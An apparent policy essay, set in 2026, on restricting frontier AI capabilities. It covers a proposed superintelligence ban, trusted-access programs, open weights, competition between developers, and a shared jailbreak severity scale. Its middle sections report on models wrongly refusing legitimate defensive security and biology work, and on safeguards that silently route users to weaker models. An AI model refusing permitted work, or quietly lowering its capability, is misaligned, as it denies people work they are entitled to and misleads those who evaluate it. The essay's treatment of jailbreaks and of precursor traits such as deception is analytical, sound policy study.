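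Defining which systems a rule covers is harder. Sanders and Casar, in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, first described systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that existing chatbots already fit that description, depending on which humans they have to match. The later wording sets a higher bar by requiring a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, but it still leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

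The ban on precursor traits comes late, because existing models seem to have several of them.

| Trait named in the bill | Signs of it in existing systems |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Mythos 5 made the training of a small language model about 70 times faster in one test |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both completed attacks on simulated company networks |
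| Uplift in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with biological or chemical weapons |
| Deceiving humans | A chatbot that can write a convincing scam email arguably qualifies |
| Modifying its own functions | An agent that rewrites its own instructions or tools arguably qualifies |

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) mainly criticizes the bill for banning systems that already exist. A single prohibited trait would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The sponsors had said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. On this reading, the bill would take away tools that programmers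 and scientists already use, and so lose the main advantage of acting early.

The bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, which requires the sort of forecast Collingridge thought people could not make. Supporters can fairly answer that a ban imposed after the precursor stage would come too late. That is a good reason to watch these traits closely and perhaps to require safeguards when they appear, but a weaker reason to treat an ability to deceive, which almost any system that writes fluently has, like an ability to design weapons.

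The definition of "advanced" AI, a system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, is much easier to check than a tendency to deceive, but it measures the size of a training run, which is only loosely related to danger. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/440 of the threshold computation. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could match the ability of a system at today's threshold with an eighth of the computation, and the pause would not apply.

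Other critics object to the ban's breadth. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that it would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. The bill would not restrict less advanced systems, and Casar said he was excited about medical uses, but a pause of unknown length could still delay them. The pause would end only when the department had its staff and rules in place, so an administration that disliked the department could prolong it by not hiring.

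Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, is more sympathetic in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. He opposes a permanent ban by one country, partly because it would leave the United States behind and partly because AI abilities are harder to measure than the ban allows for. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority "with high assurance" that they can control them.

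Aguirre's wording is a conditional commitment that reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy allowed a release to go ahead with more safeguards after an inconclusive test in 2025, whereas Aguirre's rule would stop a project after such a result. If tests stay as ambiguous as they have been for biology, his version could work much like the ban Marcus opposes, though Congress would not have to pass another law to end it. Companies would also have a strong reason to pay for better tests, where now they have only a weak one.

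Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. This is a clearer target, but the existing bill never defines the term, and a new one would have to specify how much acceleration is too much. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. So at least one leading company already relied on automated research before the evidence that might justify a rule against it began to arrive.

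## The objection from openness

Many critics of capability restrictions accept that some abilities are dangerous but argue that restrictions block legitimate science and defensive security work, and that outsiders cannot check a system they cannot fully use. They also argue that a developer that keeps the full model for itself gains power over everyone else, and that open-weight models spread benefits and scrutiny that hosted ones do not. Companies reply mainly with trusted access, outside testing and disclosure, which address some of these arguments much better than others.

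### Defenders who sound like attackers

Security work provides some of the clearest evidence of wrongful refusals, because defenders have to study attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) analyzed how three language models handled 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

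The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (making it harder to break into) and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none of those about reading logs. A person can reword a refused request, but an automated agent may fail. If refusals were independent, an agent that had to analyze a piece of malware and then harden the system would get through both steps without a refusal only about 37% of the time.

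The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized to do the work, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined a claim of authorization with words such as "exploit", but their other figures imply that there were only about ten such requests.

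The study is an imperfect guide to current products, because its models date from 2024 and it counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. Still, security professionals described a similar problem when Fable 5 came out. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran quoted in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), said that asking for secure code got him downgraded to Opus 4.8. He thought the filter relied on keywords. In the competition data, a request's overall meaning predicted refusals far better than keywords did, so Suiche may have described the effect correctly but misidentified its cause. The problem has since eased. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5.

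Critics add that safeguards burden defenders rather than attackers, who can use open-weight models or remove a model's refusals. *The Guardrails Catch The Wrong Hands* describes incident responders at Hugging Face who were slowed down by the limits on their own AI tool while facing an AI attacker with no working restraints. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* concludes that blanket refusals on hosted models do little to stop determined attackers. Such incidents show that safeguards hinder defenders, but they are poor evidence of how many attacks the safeguards stop, because an attacker who gives up leaves no incident to investigate.

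Results from Project Glasswing suggest what excluded defenders lose. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in about eight weeks, roughly 50 organizations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 security flaws that they rated high or critical. In a separate scan of open-source software, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic says 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. The company also says verifying and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. Giving many more defenders the model would therefore reduce the danger by less than these numbers suggest, at least until patching catches up.

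### Biologists and AI researchers sent to a weaker model

The day after Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic has fixed that sort of mistake, but it still sends professional biology requests to its Opus models on purpose. How much this hinders a scientist depends on how much less capable Opus is than Fable. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research in general, give a rough idea of the difference.

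| When | Fable model | Strongest Opus model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Fable 5: 24.7% | Opus 5: 29.0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1: 52.6% | Opus 5: 29.0% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2: 74.6% | Opus 5.5: 58.7% |

On this test, a scientist lost nothing by being sent to Opus 5 in August. A month later, the same fallback scored little more than half as well as Fable. A restriction can therefore come to deprive users of much more capability even if its wording stays the same.

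In biology, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 chosen targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10–15% typical of protein design today. At those rates, a laboratory that wanted ten working designs would need to test about 20 instead of 67 to 100. However, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a later protein design test, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, ahead of Mythos 5.1 and only 2.5 points behind Mythos 5.2. For this task, the safeguards may now matter more to a biologist than the choice of model.

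Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, made the same complaint about the limit on AI development. Goldman quotes his joke that Fable would refuse to help with cancer and become "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. He argued that concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity overall. The joke is an exaggeration, since most medical researchers never do the kind of work the limit targets.

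But the limit also affects some people it was not meant for. One safety researcher who trains language models from scratch found that Fable would run and monitor the training without trouble but flagged attempts to make it much more efficient, especially by analyzing records of how the chips spent their time. The researcher could not yet say how much the switch to Opus would matter. Large-scale safety research needs efficient training as much as commercial research does, so a classifier based only on the engineering will have trouble distinguishing safety work from commercial work.

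Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that AI stays safe partly because a small number of people outside the leading companies study it and help others understand it. A limit on AI development is especially likely to affect these people.

### What outsiders can check

Lambert considered the visible limits on hacking and biology consistent and within Anthropic's rights, although they could be frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user "categorically misaligned".

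Whether fallbacks are visible matters to anyone who tests models. Suppose a model solves 80% of ordinary tasks, its fallback solves 50%, and the safeguards redirect a fifth of the tasks to the fallback. The tester will measure 74%. If the fallbacks are visible, the tester can exclude those tasks and get 80%, but if the developer hides them, the tester may publish 74% as the model's real ability.

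Visible fallbacks still don't let outsiders test the restricted ability. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, compared with 61% for a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-6. According to a footnote, the two scores come from different tasks. An outsider who doubts that Anthropic's model is better can't check without access to both models.

Government institutes can do some of this checking. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the UK institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it. The model completed one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Researchers without special access can also learn something. Epoch AI compared results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests and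 concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

These findings make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's warnings about hacking as marketing. But they measure how dangerous the model is, while many critics want to know how much legitimate work the safeguards block and whether the company draws the boundary fairly. To answer those questions, an institute would need different data, including samples of blocked requests and rejected access applications. Anthropic has also kept some basic facts private. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the roughly 150 additional organizations to which it gave Mythos Preview in June.

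### Power from keeping the full model

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, made the argument about power most directly. He wrote that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while holding back others who tried to do the same, so "the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases". On this view, the limit fails even as a safety measure, because the leading company continues the supposedly dangerous research.

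Biology provides more concrete evidence. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Anthropic formed a biology research group in spring 2026 and built it a laboratory. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In August, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but said biologists and chemists would still have only Opus-class models. On September 18, a Reuters story published in the Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) described the laboratory and the company's plans for treating rare diseases. Five days later, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered an enzyme system whose function is still unknown.

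This arrangement has a reasonable safety defense. Anthropic employs the scientists in its laboratory and can watch what they do, which it can't do for a stranger who asks about virology. But whatever its reasons, it still gains an advantage over other drug developers.

A developer would have some of this advantage even without the restriction, because it can use every new model before releasing it. Lambert estimated, from imperfect evidence, that Fable 5 reached the public at least two months after Anthropic finished training it. Most professional biologists then had to wait about five more months, until Anthropic widened its verification program in the autumn. The restriction therefore extended Anthropic's lead over them from about two months to about seven. The fallback to Opus made that lead less valuable, at least until Fable 5.1 came out.

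Selective access also gives developers power over competition among their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with the model can find flaws that its rivals miss and build better products. Even if Anthropic chooses participants only by how much they can protect the public, its choice will still decide some contests between companies.

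### What open weights spread

Lambert's answer is a strong open ecosystem. He doubts that one private company will permanently control such a powerful technology, and wants models that researchers can trust, modify and control. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows one practical benefit of openness. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within three days of the model's July launch, and the company stopped taking new subscriptions. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own computers.

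Users of a downloaded model also don't depend on its developer to keep offering it. The export controls of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from every customer, but such an order can't disable a copy on a hospital's own machines. Talos, Cisco's security research group, has a similar concern about refusals and advises security teams to track how often hosted models refuse their work. It also advises them to plan for "operational sovereignty", the ability to keep working when a provider's safeguards get in the way.

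Open weights help research in ways a hosted service usually can't. Anyone can examine a model's internal activity, retrain it, or repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. The experiments on filtering and unlearning relied on this access. If researchers could only have queried the models, they could not have measured how quickly fine-tuning restores missing knowledge.

The benefits spread less widely than the word "open" suggests. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most people will use it through a company's service. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, also warns against confusing open weights with open source, which should include enough information and code for outsiders to study how the developer made the model. With weights alone, he said, "We might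 not know what's in there". Even extensive testing of such a model may not reveal what it was trained on.

Dean Ball, who had attacked Anthropic's hidden limit in June, was working for OpenAI by July, when he wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". A more useful objection is that open weights give an attacker the same independence they give the hospital. Publishing the weights is the most effective way to counter concentrated power, but it also gives up most of the means of stopping misuse.

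### Who gets trusted access

Trusted access is the companies' main answer to the complaint about blocked work. It suits the problem that Campbell and colleagues found, because anyone can type that they are authorized, but a company can check an identity document or a business registration. Approval can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon.

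By June 2026, Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organizations. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with such organizations is sensible, since fixing a flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who uses it. But Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 did, Glasswing would have reached about 0.1% of them.

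Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a larger scheme on October 6, with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules. OpenAI has its own programs, described in its *Request Daybreak Access* and its published requirements for biology.

| Program | Who can qualify | Who is left out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
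| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals who do security work and verify their identity | Users on the free plan; people who cannot verify their identity | Anthropic; target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations with proof of authorized testing work; up to 75 users | All individuals; new firms without recognized credentials | Anthropic; target of two weeks, currently longer |
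| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | All individuals; most infrastructure operators | Anthropic with the US government; no target |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | At first, everyone outside a set of US organizations | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | Vetted business customers and security practitioners | People who cannot document who they are and what they do | OpenAI |
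| OpenAI, biology research | Organizations whose research purpose fits their institution's mission | Independent biologists | OpenAI |

These programs are a good answer for security teams at established organizations, but they work less well for people on their own. An independent researcher can analyze malware and confirm flaws under Defense Access but can't apply for the level that covers writing exploits, however strong their record. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the limits hinder those researchers as well as network defenders. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

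Some exclusions follow from the purpose of the programs. A company can check a large firm's background screening and device security more easily than a freelancer's, and a stolen account with fewer safeguards would be valuable to a criminal. OpenAI says it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse. But the safety researcher whose training work Fable flagged is excluded because neither of Anthropic's programs covers AI development.

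The programs let the developer decide who gets access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, but to the same company. The US government's involvement adds an outside check at the highest level and in biology, but a foreign government then helps decide whether a scientist in Brazil or India can use the tool.

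### Open weights with limits, closed models with open rules

Openness and restriction conflict less than the dispute suggests, because "openness" can mean several things. A developer can publish the weights of a model whose training data left out a dangerous subject, as *Deep Ignorance* and Moonshot did, or keep the weights private and disclose what it restricts.

A filtered open-weight model keeps most of the benefits that Lambert and Landay want. Anyone with enough hardware can run, examine and adapt it without asking permission. It can also help some specialists whose subject the developer removed, because a virology laboratory, for example, can train the model on the missing papers itself. An attacker can do the same. Moonshot's results also suggest that this compromise works better for factual knowledge than for hacking skill.

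Publishing weights only partly answers the argument about power, because a company that does so can still keep a more capable model for itself. Moonshot, for example, had an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it released.

A developer can answer much of the argument about outside checking while keeping its model closed. It can say what it blocks, notify users each time, and publish how often it blocks harmless requests and misses harmful ones. Anthropic does the first two for most of its limits but publishes only partial error figures. Disclosure also helps a blocked biologist or security engineer decide when to use another tool, but it doesn't give them the answer they wanted. It doesn't reduce the developer's lead either, so Howard's complaint still applied just as much after Anthropic made its AI development limit visible.

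The companies' replies therefore weaken the argument about concentrated power the least, and trusted access strengthens it in one respect by letting developers choose among their customers. The obvious remedy is for someone else to make those choices. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also set the criteria for trusted access and hear appeals from people whom a company turns down. To address Howard's objection, it would also need authority over developers' own use of restricted abilities, so that Anthropic's biology laboratory had to meet the same standards as an outside one.

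## The objection from competition

An independent body could hear a blocked biologist's appeal, but it couldn't stop a rival company from selling the biologist a less restricted model. Some critics therefore think it is pointless for one company to restrict its model alone. They argue that the company loses users to a developer that doesn't, so the harm still occurs and the careful company has less money and influence to make the industry safer.

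This objection combines the claim that harmful use will move to a rival's model with the claim that revenue will too, and either can be true without the other. A malicious user can take a refused request to another model within minutes. An ordinary customer may also send one refused task elsewhere but keep paying for the first model because it is better at everything else, so harmful use can move faster than revenue.

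### Companies and countries

The objection has a commercial form, which concerns customers and investors, and a national form, which is that American limits will help China get ahead. The two forms are arguments against different restrictions. A filter that keeps the public from using Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability may reduce Anthropic's sales, but it does little to weaken the United States in a contest with other governments, because it doesn't stop Anthropic from developing that ability or the US government from using it. A pause in research would affect that contest much more, even if no customer noticed it.

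Officials tend to put commercial and national security concerns together. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between AI companies and the government essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security."

A restriction can even help a country keep its lead. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a company copying Fable's answers would have found few about hacking. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the protection lasted only a few months before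 K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks.

### Two firms and a penalty

A simple game shows why companies might drop limits that all of them would prefer to keep. Two companies sell similar models, and each decides whether to restrict a dangerous ability. The payoffs are invented numbers for long-term profit, with company A's listed first.

| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
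| **A restricts** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A does not restrict** | 12, 7 | 8, 8 |

Companies A and B each get 10 if both restrict their models and 8 if neither does, perhaps because unrestricted models lead to scandals that hurt the whole industry. But if only B restricts, A gets 12, since it wins over some of B's frustrated customers. If only A restricts, it gets 7. A therefore does better by not restricting, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so neither restricts and both get 8 instead of 10.

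A penalty of 3 for releasing an unrestricted model reverses this. If B restricts, A now gets 9 by dropping its limits and 10 by keeping them. If B doesn't restrict, A gets 5 by dropping its limits and 7 by keeping them. Both companies therefore restrict, and neither incurs the penalty.

A smaller penalty may work on only one of the two companies. With a penalty of 1.5, A would drop its limits if B kept them (10.5 against 10) but keep them if B dropped them (7 against 6.5), so one company would keep its limits and the other would drop them. Enforcement also matters, because a company that expects to escape the penalty half the time will treat a penalty of 3 as if it were 1.5.

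Companies that expect to compete for years may not need a penalty to keep their limits. Suppose each company keeps its limits until the other drops its own, then drops them permanently. A company that drops its limits first gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every year after that. Keeping them is worthwhile if the company values a profit next year at more than half of the same profit this year. But each company has to be able to see whether the other has kept its limits, which is much easier when the limits are visible to users.

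### Do customers leave?

In the example, a careful company whose rival has dropped its limits gets a payoff of 7 if it keeps its own limits and 8 if it drops them, so it drops them. If keeping them gave a payoff of 8.5, it would keep them.

There is little evidence on whether customers leave restricted models, and most of it is indirect. Few Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback, so most customers rarely had a reason to leave. But Anthropic loosened its hacking safeguards in September partly in response to complaints, which suggests it worried about losing some customers. Security professionals and biologists have more reason to leave than most customers.

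Some rivals have restricted their own models instead of taking advantage of Anthropic's limits. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and would at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Both companies were preparing to go public and had to convince investors that they were growing and governments that their models were safe. Investors may therefore reward some restrictions, at least when they fear a scandal more than lost sales.

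Moonshot also gave up little that ordinary customers wanted when it filtered hacking data out of K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These cases suggest that competition does not prevent a company from restricting an ability that few customers pay for. They provide less evidence about abilities central to the product. A company that made its model worse at programming in order to make it worse at hacking would probably lose far more customers than Moonshot or OpenAI risked losing.

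### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China proposed its own limits on exporting AI technology, although the national form of the objection often assumes that China will supply whatever American companies withhold. A draft from its commerce and science ministries, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until November 15, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

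China's Ministry of Commerce explained its draft export rules in answers to reporters, published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The ministry said that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and that it could endanger everyone if it reached malicious groups. American companies give much the same reasons for the hacking limits on their AI systems.

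However, the draft controls technology transfers and does not limit what a model will do for its users. Foreign customers could still use a restricted Chinese model through an app or an API. Developers that publish AI technology openly would qualify for automatic licenses, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, while the registration rule was in force.

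The draft is therefore evidence that the Chinese government sees some of the same dangers, but weak evidence that Chinese companies will stop offering hacking help abroad. It also includes solar manufacturing, which suggests that China wants to protect its industries as well as prevent misuse.

### How long a lead lasts

A leading company's restriction can keep an ability scarce only until others can offer it. In July 2026, the UK institute AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. A competitor with a closed model may catch up sooner, though it can restrict its model too.

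During that time, attackers can't get equivalent help elsewhere, so the claim that the harm will occur anyway is mostly wrong. Each more capable model also starts a new delay, so a company that always restricts its newest hacking abilities can keep attackers several months behind the best models, even though open-weight models eventually match each one.

The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If they were right, a delay of four to seven months could double that time.

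Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks. At that pace, defenders would find roughly 22,000 to 38,000 in the four to seven months before open models caught up, though they could not patch them as fast. A hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable equipment would finish only a third to three fifths of the work in that time. The delay therefore helps most with software that a company can update centrally, and least with old machines that someone has to replace by hand.

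### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written the objection into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

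Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and warns that the company's own use of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but required it then to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Time magazine reported that the replacement policy of February 2026 promised a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believed the company led the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

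A relaxation clause can help maintain limits if rivals treat it as a threat. In the two-firm example, a company that knows its rival will relax its own limits in response can expect 8 after the first year, which makes the first-year 12 less attractive. But the threat works only on a company that benefits from others' limits. It probably won't deter an open-weight developer that already releases models with weak safeguards.

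The clauses can also lead one company after another to weaken its safeguards. If one company releases an unprotected model, a second may loosen its limits, and a third may then cite both to justify loosening its own. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the others slows this process, but a company needs very few safeguards to be more protective than a rival that has none.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

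After the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, proposed a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to intervene.

The draft scale that Anthropic published in July runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Four scores determine the level:

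- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0. The final level can be higher than the scores imply, but not lower.

By this standard, the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 would apparently have scored zero for the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Weaker models could find those vulnerabilities too. A shared scale might have prevented the suspension, or at least forced the government to explain why it disagreed. It could also reassure a company that officials would treat a rival's jailbreak the same way.

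The scale has the same weakness as a relaxation clause, because its baseline moves. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been severe, but one that reveals it now scores zero because every scanner can detect it. Lowering the score makes sense when defenders have had years to fix a flaw, but less sense when the baseline moves because a rival has released a reckless model, since defenders may have had no time to respond.

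The scale also measures only how badly a safeguard fails. No one needs to jailbreak a model that never refuses, so there is nothing to score, and a company could get a clean record by putting no limits on its models. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

### Laws that cover only some competitors

A law could impose the penalty in the two-firm example, but current laws are far too weak to do so. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to publish and follow their own policies. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

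The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up a September accord between the White House and technology companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord includes internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

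The government may also be intervening privately. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime." Such interventions can restrain a company, but smaller competitors and the public can't check whether the government treats everyone equally.

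The national objection is hardest to answer when a law applies to only one of two competitors. Suppose company A is American and faces the penalty of 3, while company B is foreign and does not. A does better by restricting, whatever B does, and B then does better by not restricting. The law therefore lowers A's payoff from 8 to 7 and raises B's from 8 to 12.

The United States can reduce this problem by applying the same rules to any company that sells there. A foreign developer that wanted American customers would then face at least part of the penalty. But the law would do little about open-weight models that people had already downloaded, so covering everyone would still require a treaty or parallel laws in other countries.

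### When joint limits look like a cartel

The opposite criticism of limits that bind every company is that they protect established companies from competition. This is a serious charge because the table in the two-firm example would describe a cartel if "restrict" meant "keep prices high". Antitrust law generally tries to keep companies competing, even if they would all earn more by cooperating, because customers usually benefit from competition.

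On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent other subscribers across the country.

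The lawsuit focuses on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed that day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Their description of competitive pressure is close to the objection from competition, but the plaintiffs use the statement as evidence that the companies were already coordinating.

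The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their argument is therefore compatible with the penalty in the two-firm example but not with a private agreement that has the same effect.

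A shared restriction on one dangerous ability should be easier to defend than a general slowdown, because slower progress affects everyone who pays for a model, while a block on writing exploits affects relatively few people. But even a narrow limit can favor large companies if good safeguards are expensive. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. A safeguard team that costs $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual sales, but 20% at one with $100 million.

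Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as New York did by setting a revenue threshold. This protects new competitors, but a small developer can still publish a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would target the danger better, although small companies would then need help paying for the tests and safeguards.

Companies and antitrust experts disagree about whether safety talks need a legal exemption. Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions, and asked for a narrow waiver. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

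Guidance seems the better place to start. Regulators could say that companies may share jailbreaks and agree on how to rate them, while leaving agreements about prices, release dates or the overall pace of development open to challenge. This would protect the cooperation least likely to harm customers, though it would not settle whether a joint slowdown is ever justified.

### The dispute over cryptography

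Cryptography is a useful test of the objection because several competitors were making progress at about the same time. The encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A model that finds a faster method could weaken this encryption wherever it is used.

At first, Anthropic published such findings openly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could not be better because the world was already moving to post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

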